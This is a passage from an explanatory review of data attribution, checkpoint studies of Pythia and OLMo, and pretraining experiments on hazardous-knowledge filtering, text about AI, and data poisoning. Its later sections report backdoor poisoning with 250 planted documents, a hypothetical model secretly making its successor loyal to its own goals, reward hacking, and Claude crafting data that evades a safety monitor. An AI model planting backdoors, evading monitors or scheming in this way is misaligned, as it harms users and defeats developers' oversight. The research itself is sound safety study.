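A training example can also help a model at one stage of training and hinder it at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a small network that learns the properties of animals and plants. While the network is learning to distinguish animals from plants, training on "dog" improves its predictions for "sparrow". Later, when it is learning to distinguish mammals from birds, training on "dog" makes those predictions worse. The researchers confirmed the pattern by retraining without "dog". When they removed examples only for short periods, the effect was largest at the predicted peak of influence.

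Lee, Smith and colleagues then applied Bayesian influence functions to Pythia checkpoints. The influence of repeated patterns on one another began to grow around step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then declined. Opening and closing brackets helped the model predict each other very early in training, but this soon reversed. They did not check the Pythia results by retraining, but they did train a separate small language model with extra weight on repeated patterns. This sped up the formation of induction heads much more when the extra weight was added just as the heads began to form than when it was added earlier.

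An influence score from the finished model can therefore miss a text that mattered early in training. Adding up scores from many checkpoints doesn't fully fix this, because positive and negative influences can cancel out. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), a position paper, argues that researchers should judge attribution methods by how well they guide decisions about training data. It also warns that the examples that influenced a model most in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train on next.

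### Tracing facts in a large corpus

The largest of these attribution experiments used Google DeepMind's own models instead of an open suite. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and searched all 365 million of its passages for those that influenced the model's answers to about 5,400 factual questions. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers, corrects it for curvature and scales it to a standard length. Without the scaling, long irrelevant passages ranked highest. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes.

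Retraining was not feasible, so the team used a substitute called tail-patching. They trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, without using the model.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
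|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model. Many of TrackStar's passages only made the answer seem more likely in general. For a question about where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, its top passage was about a different Alemayehu. The model apparently based its answer, Addis Ababa, on the name. With larger models and longer training, the influential passages stated the fact more often.

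Chang and colleagues treat the tail-patch result as a measure of influence. It measures what the model would gain from training on a passage now, whereas the original question was what the model would lack if it had never seen the passage. A model that has already learned a fact from a passage may gain little from training on it again, so passages that state the fact could score poorly even if the model learned it from them.

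### Matching text with OLMoTrace

Users of Ai2's models have a much faster tool, OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which finds word-for-word matches between a model's response and its training data. For OLMo-2's 32-billion-parameter chat model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per response.

This is possible because the index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the response, the program looks up where the response from that word onward would fall in that order. One of the two entries next to that point must contain the longest match. The program repeats this for every word, keeps the matches made up of the least common words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by relevance using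 BM25.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the response. A model may produce a common phrase that it would have learned without them. In one of their examples, a line of arithmetic in a correct solution also appears in the training data, but the model might have calculated it. The tool also misses text that a model learned from a differently worded source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on program code with renamed variables. The tool did well on fragments of 7 tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a method that tolerates small changes did.

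OLMoTrace is still useful for finding candidate documents. If a suspicious sentence has a long match in a single document, that document is an obvious one to remove in a retraining experiment.

### Why near-duplicates break single-document attribution

Removing one document reveals little if the training data contains others like it. In an invented example, a model gives a passage a log-likelihood of −90 if it has never seen it, −12 after nine copies and −10 after ten. Removing one of the ten copies lowers the log-likelihood by only 2, while removing all ten lowers it by 80. The ten separate effects therefore add up to 20, a quarter of the effect of removing all the copies together. Influence functions have the same problem because they estimate the effect of each text while all the others stay in place.

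Differently worded documents can cause similar trouble if they state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. They varied the number of documents per fact and measured what share of the right documents each attribution method ranked at the top. In one of two tasks, increasing the number from 1 to 50 reduced this share from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, a popular gradient method, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC.

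Part of the cause lies in the loss function. If the model gives a token probability p, the usual gradient for that token contains a factor of 1 − p:

usual gradient = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

At p = 0.99, only 1% of the log-odds gradient remains, so the tokens that state a well-learned fact contribute almost nothing. Averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution further with less relevant words. Yu and colleagues removed the 1 − p factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. This raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. Removing the factor also improved predictions of retraining results on an existing benchmark, by up to 4.9 times.

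A better ranking helps find the documents behind a fact, but it doesn't mean the model needed any particular one of them. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing one may change little, so a small influence estimate for each may be correct.

Meeus and colleagues therefore propose studying the whole distribution of influence on a text, including the influence of every other training text. Their 1,000 models, each trained on a random half of 1,500 items, made this possible. For any two items, they could compare the models that had trained on the first with those that hadn't:

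influence of i on t = average loss on t without i − average loss on t with i

All 2.25 million of these comparisons used the same 1,000 models. For a unique item, the largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest, compared with only 1.3 times for an item with near-copies. For one item with four near-copies, the five largest influences came from the item itself and those copies. A small ratio is therefore a sign that a text has near-copies, even if nobody has searched for duplicates. When the researchers repeated the analysis on a collection of photographs, the images with the smallest ratios had near-copies that they had not planted.

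The full calculation is feasible only for small datasets. Comparing Pythia's 146 million sequences would take about 20 quadrillion comparisons. Each comparison also measures the effect of only one item, with about half of its near-copies still in the training data on average. To measure what a group of items contributes together, researchers have to remove the whole group and retrain. Hubble measures such joint effects directly, but only for texts that its designers selected before training.

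## When abilities appear during training: checkpoints and repeated runs

Data attribution means identifying which texts gave a model an ability. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to see when the model acquired the ability and what else changed at about the same time, which they cannot learn from the finished model alone. Pythia's checkpoints cover only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that many developers add afterwards.

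The order of events can rule out some explanations. If a model can already do a task before a component forms, that component isn't responsible for the early success. But when two changes appear together, a third may have caused both. This is a serious problem in Pythia around step 1,000, because models of every size are improving rapidly in many ways at that point, and the learning rate peaks only a few hundred steps later.

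### Term frequency and accuracy

Earlier studies had found that language models do arithmetic more accurately with numbers that are common in their training data. In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues studied when this pattern appears during training by testing several checkpoints of the deduplicated models on addition, multiplication and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

The arithmetic questions had the form "What is 24 times 18?", with a first number from 0 to 99 and a second from 1 to 50. For each first number, the team averaged the model's accuracy over all the second numbers and compared this average with how often the first number occurred in the text the model had processed by that checkpoint. For TriviaQA, the team counted how often the main terms of a question and its answer occurred together in a training sequence.

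Biderman and colleagues report a "phase change" after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. From then on, accuracy correlated with term frequency in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more. They found little correlation at earlier checkpoints or in smaller models.

Their own figures for multiplication look more gradual. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between problems whose first number is in the most frequent tenth and those whose first number is in the least frequent tenth. Each prompt included four worked examples.

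| Model | Step 13,000 | 39,000 | 65,000 | 91,000 | 117,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.8 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| 2.8 billion | 12.6 | 33.6 | 34.4 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 66.0 |
| 12 billion | 13.2 | 29.0 | 47.0 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 75.6 |

In both larger models, the gap had reached about 30 points by step 39,000, and it kept growing long after step 65,000. The result also depends on the prompt. Without worked examples, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's gap never exceeded 11 points and ended at 4.

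The correlation may appear late because the ability itself appears late. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters rarely answered correctly even with 16 worked examples, and a model that gets nearly everything wrong can't do much better on common terms than on rare ones.

Frequency is also confounded with difficulty. Small and round numbers are probably among the most common, and they are easier to multiply, so a model that has learned a general method for multiplying might still do better on frequent numbers. To separate the effects of frequency and difficulty, researchers would have to assign frequencies at random, as the Hubble team did with duplicate counts.

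The mislabelled 2.8-billion-parameter model is a smaller concern. It probably trained on the standard Pile, so the team may have counted terms in the wrong version of the corpus, but numbers probably rank similarly by frequency in both versions.

### How gradual change can look sudden

As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that emergent abilities may look sudden only because of the way researchers score the models. Many tests give no credit for partial progress. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the reported ability as:

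A = P(Z > τ)

Here Z is a continuous measure of how well the model does, and τ is the pass mark. A can rise steeply even if Z improves slowly. For example, suppose a correct answer consists of ten tokens, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right:

| Chance of getting each token right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

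The first row rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. The exact-match test used to study "emergent memorization" can produce the same sudden rise.

The scoring method doesn't seem to explain every jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams using continuous measures, including the probability of the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level.

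Even probability can exaggerate a jump. If the log-odds of the right answer rise steadily from −6 to 6, the probability goes from 0.2% to 99.8%, and about three quarters of that rise happens as the log-odds go from −2 to 2. A jump in the log-odds too would be stronger evidence.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) shows that averaging the loss can hide many abrupt improvements behind a smooth curve, because they happen at different times for different kinds of text.

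Researchers also can't see how a model changes between checkpoints. Pythia has none between steps 512 and 1,000, a span of about a billion tokens, so a change that takes 400 steps there looks instantaneous. The checkpoints in the multiplication table are 26,000 steps apart, or about 55 billion tokens, so they can't show whether the gap grew smoothly or in several jumps.

### Induction heads across checkpoints

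Induction heads are the best-studied example of a mechanism that forms during training. They depend on another kind of attention head, the previous-token head, which is in an earlier layer and adds information about the preceding token to each position. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later "A" again. The previous-token head adds to the position of B the information that A came before it. At the second A, the induction head attends to that position and makes B more probable as the next token.

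According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models they studied. The models' use of earlier context improved sharply in the same period, and the training loss showed a small bump.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) followed this transition in five Pythia runs with 70 to 410 million parameters, including standard and deduplicated models. He gave the models random sequences of tokens, which a model can't predict from what it has learned about language. Each sequence was repeated once, and he measured how much better the models predicted the second copy than the first. He also measured how strongly individual heads behaved like previous-token heads and induction heads, on scales where 1 is a perfect match.

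At step 512, the previous-token score was already 0.37, about ten times its starting level, but the induction score was only 0.019 and the second copy was hardly easier to predict than the first. At the next checkpoint, step 1,000, the induction score was 0.93 and each repeated token was about 16,000 times more probable the second time. All five runs made the jump between these two checkpoints. The ability isn't always permanent. The 70-million-parameter model's induction score had fallen to 0.36 by about step 32,000.

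These results fit the proposed mechanism, in which the previous-token head has to form first. But the public checkpoints can't show whether the induction head formed before the model's predictions improved or whether some runs made the transition earlier than others. To get a closer view, Lee, Smith and colleagues retrained the 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. The induction scores began to rise just before repeated passages gained influence on one another.

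Pythia's early checkpoints are still unusual, but OLMo's can also be early enough to study how induction heads emerge. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes Pythia as the only suitable family available, because the first OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens. However, Howe found an OLMo model that had a previous-token head after 8 billion tokens but didn't pass his test for copying until 12 billion.

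More complex mechanisms seem to appear later in training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000, followed around step 16,000 by function-vector heads, which encode the task that a set of examples illustrates. The models' ability to learn a task from examples began to improve when the induction heads appeared and then kept improving gradually, so the timing of the improvement alone can't show how much each kind of head contributes.

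### From timing to causes

Researchers often test what a head does by disabling it in the finished model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that this shows only that the ability depends on the head at that checkpoint, not that the ability developed because the head formed. To test whether it did, researchers have to change when or whether the head forms, as Olsson and colleagues did by altering the architecture and Chen, Luo and Pan did by altering Pythia's training data.

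Howe's experiments with small models show why such tests matter. He trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the seed. The order in which the models formed a previous-token head almost perfectly matched the order in which they acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977), and the head formed a median of 975 steps before induction. He then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful in its own right, and blocked induction in ten models, but the head still formed in all ten. A previous-token head is therefore a good early sign of induction in some settings, but it doesn't guarantee that induction will follow.

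Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested causes directly in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. For tasks such as completing a repeated string, they found the first checkpoint at which the model's most probable next token was correct. They then copied the attention patterns (how much each token draws on earlier ones) from that checkpoint into the one just before it.

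Copying the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could therefore already do much of the remaining computation, and its main problem was attending to the wrong tokens. The experiment doesn't explain why training produced the right patterns when it did. The team also chose the heads that helped most on the tested prompt, so the result may not hold for other prompts. When the team compared several copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of most important heads overlapped by only 23% on average, compared with 5% expected by chance.

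The point in training when models learned to complete the repeated string varied greatly with the seed. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. With one run per size, a researcher could easily mistake an effect of the seed for an effect of size.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a similar problem in small models trained on addition. At many model sizes, performance on numbers longer than those in training fell into two clusters, one high and one low. Depending on which random seeds the researchers chose, performance could appear to improve smoothly with size or to jump suddenly.

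### PolyPythias

EleutherAI originally decided against repeating its Pythia runs. Biderman and colleagues estimated that running 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars. In 2025, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues released EleutherAI's PolyPythias, a cheaper set of repeat runs with nine new seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the original models, there are now 50 runs and about 7,000 checkpoints.

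The new runs use the standard Pile and Pythia's original settings. The seed affects the starting weights, the data order, and how documents are joined into training sequences, so both the sequences and their order differ between runs.

At each model size, benchmark scores followed similar paths across repeated runs, first clearly improving around step 1,000. The team also trained simple classifiers to extract linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal states. This information became easier to extract at similar times in models of every size, mostly between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

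Individual answers were much less stable. The team measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5 on the two benchmarks the paper features. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on about 63%. Two seeds can therefore score almost the same while getting different questions right. Scores on gender-bias benchmarks also varied widely, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute mainly to unreliable tests. This is another reason to be cautious about the small bias changes in EleutherAI's pronoun experiment.

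Seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters were the only clear outliers among the 50 runs. Both had sudden spikes in training loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. The researchers summarized each checkpoint with statistics about its weights, such as their average size and spread, and fitted a model that assigned every checkpoint to one of five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers departed from this order well before their accuracy fell, and later returned to earlier states.

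The time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy at 410 million parameters, but that regression used only ten runs, two of which were outliers. At the other sizes, which had no outliers, the figure ranged from 3% to 75%. A reliable forecast also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and stopping a bad run that late would save little computing.

In PolyPythias, Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that core abilities emerge at a consistent stage of training, while Baherwani and colleagues conclude that they emerge at random. The two groups measured different things. Van der Wal and colleagues averaged results over benchmarks with many questions, and after step 3,000 their evaluations were 10,000 steps apart. Baherwani and colleagues looked for the moment when a model first got a single prompt right. A model can learn individual tasks at unpredictable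 times and still improve steadily on average.

### Can a twin replace a second seed?

PolyPythias only includes models with up to 410 million parameters. For most of the larger sizes, the closest thing to a second run is the model of the same size trained on deduplicated data, and some researchers treat it as one.

*The Garden of Forking Paths* (Nicolini, Staiano and colleagues, 2024) appears to support this. The researchers tracked the weights of the layer that turns a model's internal state into predictions of the next token. The weights spread out gradually at first, then split into two groups, one on each side of zero. The split came after about 80,000 steps in the 70-million-parameter model and 105,000 in the 160-million-parameter one. They state that models trained on the two versions of the Pile behaved similarly.

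Their published comparison can't establish this because it doesn't show any model size with both corpora. The two smaller models, with 14 and 31 million parameters, are labelled as standard, and the two larger ones are labelled as deduplicated. They give no statistical measure of similarity, and they suggest that duplicates may delay the split. The 14-million and 31-million models that EleutherAI published as standard at the time had also been trained on the deduplicated Pile, so all four models probably trained on the same corpus.

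A twin can still help check a result. If the result appears in both models, it probably doesn't depend on one data order or on the duplicates, but if the models differ, the cause could be either deduplication or chance. The original Pythia models also share a seed, so agreement between twins provides little evidence about the effect of different starting weights.

Two runs also give a very poor estimate of random variation. Even if deduplication had no effect and the results followed a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation would run from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. At 2.8 billion parameters, the two current models appear to be copies of a single run, so their agreement provides no evidence.

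At 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, researchers can check whether the deduplicated model's result falls within the range of the ten standard models trained with different seeds. If it usually does for a given measurement, it is more reasonable to treat the standard and deduplicated models as replicates at larger sizes.

### Recent studies of the checkpoints

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) asked whether individual units in a model's internal state have meanings that recur in other models. At each of 29 checkpoints, they took two Pythia models of the same size with different seeds. They matched each unit in one model to the unit in the other that responded most similarly to a set of sentences, then measured how strongly the matched units' responses correlated on new sentences. They then rotated one model's internal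 coordinates at random, which keeps the information but mixes the units.

If individual units had no special meaning, the rotation would make no difference. Across five model sizes, it lowered the correlation by an average of 0.003 before training and 0.014 at the end. The effect is small, but it grew during training at every size, so most of it is learned. Unlike induction, it developed slowly. Most of the increase came after about step 30,000, but that period covers nearly 80% of training, so growth didn't necessarily speed up.

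In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 19 checkpoints from one training run of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They measured how easily a token's source document can be identified from its internal representation, and how many independent directions the representations within a document vary along. In trained models from several families, the later layers fall within a similar range on both measures. In the Pythia run, the share of later-layer representations in this range jumped from almost zero to a large majority between steps 256 and 512.

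Song and colleagues interpret the jump as a phase transition and compare it to the formation of induction heads. The two probably aren't the same event, because induction heads in Howe's smaller models formed only after step 512. EleutherAI saved no checkpoints between steps 256 and 512, so the change could have taken the whole interval, during which the model trained on more than 500 million tokens. Repeating the measurement on the ten 410-million-parameter runs would show whether the change depends on the seed, but measuring how sudden it is would require retraining with more frequent checkpoints.

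## Pretraining pairs that differ in safety-relevant text

Researchers have also studied safety by training two models on data that differs only in its text about a dangerous subject, or about how AI systems behave, and comparing what the models know or do. Developers could act on the results directly because they choose their own training data.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that has never read about specialist biology related to biological weapons can still work out much of it from related subjects. They trained several models with the same architecture as Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of more selective text.

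One model trained on all the text, and the others trained on text filtered in one of two ways. The keyword filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, or 8.42% of the web documents. The two-stage filter sent these documents to a small classifier, which put some of them back. The filtered models trained on a little of their remaining text more than once, so that all the models had the same amount of training.

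The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. This left 868 questions. The team also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options together and the team compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer.

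| Filter in first stage / second stage | Hazardous, multiple choice | Hazardous, harder version | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword / keyword | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword / two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage / two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage / keyword | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder version but still scored 9 to 12 points above chance on the multiple-choice version, possibly because they could reach some answers by elimination. Their general scores hardly changed.

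Each row is a single model, so chance could explain the gap, but this is unlikely because the four filtered models scored close together and all were well below the unfiltered one. However, models with the same first-stage filter appear to share that part of their training, so the four are not independent runs.

A more serious limitation is that the filters removed far more than their target. In the team's tests, the keyword filter caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44–58% of the documents it flagged were on target. That share was probably lower in the real corpus, where target documents are rarer. With the classifier set to remove only documents it rated more likely than not to be on target, the keyword filter and classifier together removed 0.94% of the web documents, about a ninth of what the keyword filter removed alone.

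The filtered models therefore also missed a lot of ordinary biology and medicine. The comparison shows the effect of removing this whole body of text, but some of that effect may come from removing the harmless part.

Filtering smaller units of text might help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier research that found unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents also discards good data. *DETER* (2026), which presents another way to suppress knowledge during pretraining, reports that Rathi and Radford found token filtering gives a better trade-off between what a model loses and what it keeps, and works better at larger scales.

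### Relearning the removed material

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues tested how easily the filtered models could regain the missing knowledge. They trained the models on two passes through 24,453 papers about the removed subjects. This took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens.

The filtered models' resistance was substantial throughout and lasted more than ten times as long as that of models protected by circuit breaking, a method that disrupts how a finished model processes a chosen subject. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

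The team acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not many. The 305 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the original training, so the experiment can't show how long the gap would last against someone with more data.

Filtering gave little protection when the prompt contained the missing information. The team had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the papers' abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking impaired the models' ability to use information in the prompt, so the two methods complement each other. However, no defence the team tested withstood further training combined with supplied text.

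In an October 2026 reply, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues dispute the result on relearning. They point out that many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs, and that further training changes some of these sets faster than others. A model may therefore be slow to relearn a subject because of how its weights are scaled, even if it is not missing any knowledge.

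Researchers rescaled some of the weights in the released filtered and unfiltered models without changing the models' outputs, then trained each version on WMDP-Bio for 293 updates.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

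On the training questions, rescaling removed the filtered model's apparent resistance to relearning, and it could also make the unfiltered model relearn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to prevent relearning once scaling is accounted for.

That goes further than their evidence. On held-back questions, the rescaled filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one, although this difference is uncertain with only three training runs per version. Their test was also about a thirty-fourth as long as the original, and a difference in missing knowledge might matter more in a longer test. But they show that the speed of relearning is an unreliable measure of how much knowledge a model lacks. Rescaling does not affect scores measured before any further training, because it leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

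The same paper also provides some evidence that training order affects relearning. A 160-million-parameter Pythia model tended to relearn a task faster if the text that taught the task had come later in training, which is consistent with the recency effect.

### Training on text about AI

Filtering may work better for facts than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained with it. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a model needs no particular knowledge to be rude or compliant.

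A model's behavior when told that it is an AI assistant is also a tendency. Training data contains many novels, news stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. A model might learn from them that AI behaves this way, and then do the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), where "misalignment" means acting against the intentions of the system's builders.

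The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. The first was based on the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. The second was trained with repeats of other text in place of text about AI and about hostile non-human intelligences, which had made up 9.3% of the web documents. The third and fourth were trained on all the original text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly and well, respectively.

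The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the team generated about 2,800 documents of each kind describing AI systems in similar situations. It generated none for the other 1,503, to check whether the effect would carry over to them.

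| Training data | Misaligned answers, questions with matching documents | Misaligned answers, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the other questions. Documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by 6 points on the matching questions and not at all on the others.

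A model choosing at random between two options would give the misaligned answer half the time. The 51% is therefore indistinguishable from chance, and even the unfiltered model's 45% is close to it. These scores may only show that a weak model has no clear preference until it is trained on thousands of documents that supply one, so they don't show that either model prefers the misaligned action.

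The filtered model gave misaligned answers less often, which suggests that ordinary text about AI makes such answers more common. However, the filter removed all kinds of discussion of AI, friendly or hostile, so this comparison can't show that stories about bad AI are responsible.

Adding text thus worked better than removing it, whereas for biology, removing text worked better. When O'Brien and colleagues added documents with false information about the dangerous subjects, the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge often rose. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

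### How much survives later training

The further training that turns a base model into an assistant could override whatever the model learned from stories about AI. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, first on 2.15 million conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

After further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model gave misaligned answers to 34% of the matching questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AI. Most of the earlier difference between the models remained. However, only a small part of the further training concerned safety, mainly toxic content and dangerous requests. Training against deception or power-seeking might have narrowed the gap.

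The model trained on documents about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. One suggested explanation is that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has already learned about it. In other runs, which added the documents late in training, the higher rate of misalignment persisted. This evidence doesn't show that more text about misaligned AI generally makes a finished assistant worse.

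When the team added the documents about aligned AI only in the last 1% of training, the finished assistant gave misaligned answers 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were spread over the whole run. The late version used about a tenth as many tokens from these documents. This result fits the recency effect in Pythia and Hubble.

A full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, and the team trained only one model per condition. Its error bars cover variation across eight prompt wordings but not between training runs. PolyPythias found large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias, so a 6-point rise could easily be chance. A drop of more than 30 points on both sets of questions is much harder to explain by chance. Because late additions take little compute to repeat, researchers could check the smaller effects by rerunning the last 1% of training from a shared checkpoint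 with several seeds.

A larger problem is that the test asks the model to choose the better of two described actions, which is far easier than behaving well during a long task, when no one has listed the options. The model may have learned only to pick the answer that sounds responsible. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are too weak for realistic tests with tools and long tasks. The added documents also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points. In the model that received the documents throughout training, the score on a test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55%.

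Results are mixed on whether training on documents can prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic prevented it in 2025 by training on documents that broke the association between bad behaviour and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task). But Tice and colleagues found that their documents gave no protection against emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that fine-tuning on artificial documents did not prevent emergent misalignment when the bad behaviour was reward hacking.

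### How many planted documents are enough

Outsiders can also influence training data, because much of it comes from public websites. An attacker might plant documents that teach a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Researchers used to assume that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack.

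*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The planted documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger, which is a harmless behaviour. The researchers compared each model's output with and without the trigger, so every model served as its own control. They also trained every configuration with three seeds, making this the best replicated of the pretraining experiments described here.

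At every model size, 250 documents were enough but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter model.

The runs used only three document counts (100, 250 and 500), so the number needed could have doubled undetected between the smallest and largest models. The checkpoints give a finer measure. Because the planted documents were spread evenly over training, the point at which the behaviour appeared shows roughly how many each model needed. That point was similar at all sizes, especially in the runs with 500 documents.

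This seems to conflict with Hubble, where a larger corpus diluted memorized text. The results differ partly because Souly and colleagues mostly increased model and corpus size together. Larger models learn more from each example, which can offset the dilution, as it did for Bordt and colleagues' contaminated test questions.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the attack worked about equally well when the team trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. The kind of learning may also matter. Later training on ordinary text is unlikely to change the model's response to a trigger phrase that never occurs in that text. Producing gibberish is much simpler than reproducing a passage word for word, so a weaker trace may be enough.

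In a second set of experiments, the team resumed training Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model from a checkpoint midway through its run and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour. The team did not test whether such behaviours survive the training that turns a model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviours need more documents.

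### Judging documents one at a time

Developers usually screen training data by judging each document separately. This is reasonable for facts, since a document that teaches a fact usually has to state it, but it is less reliable for behaviour.

Harmful training data can look harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's Claude to write data that would pass a safety monitor but still make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured Claude, because it could practise against the monitor and the monitor resembled only one of several defences Anthropic uses.

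A document's effect can also depend on the rest of the data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed this with lists of numbers. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user named Michael. The resulting lists contained no German, and when they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them, it never answered in German.

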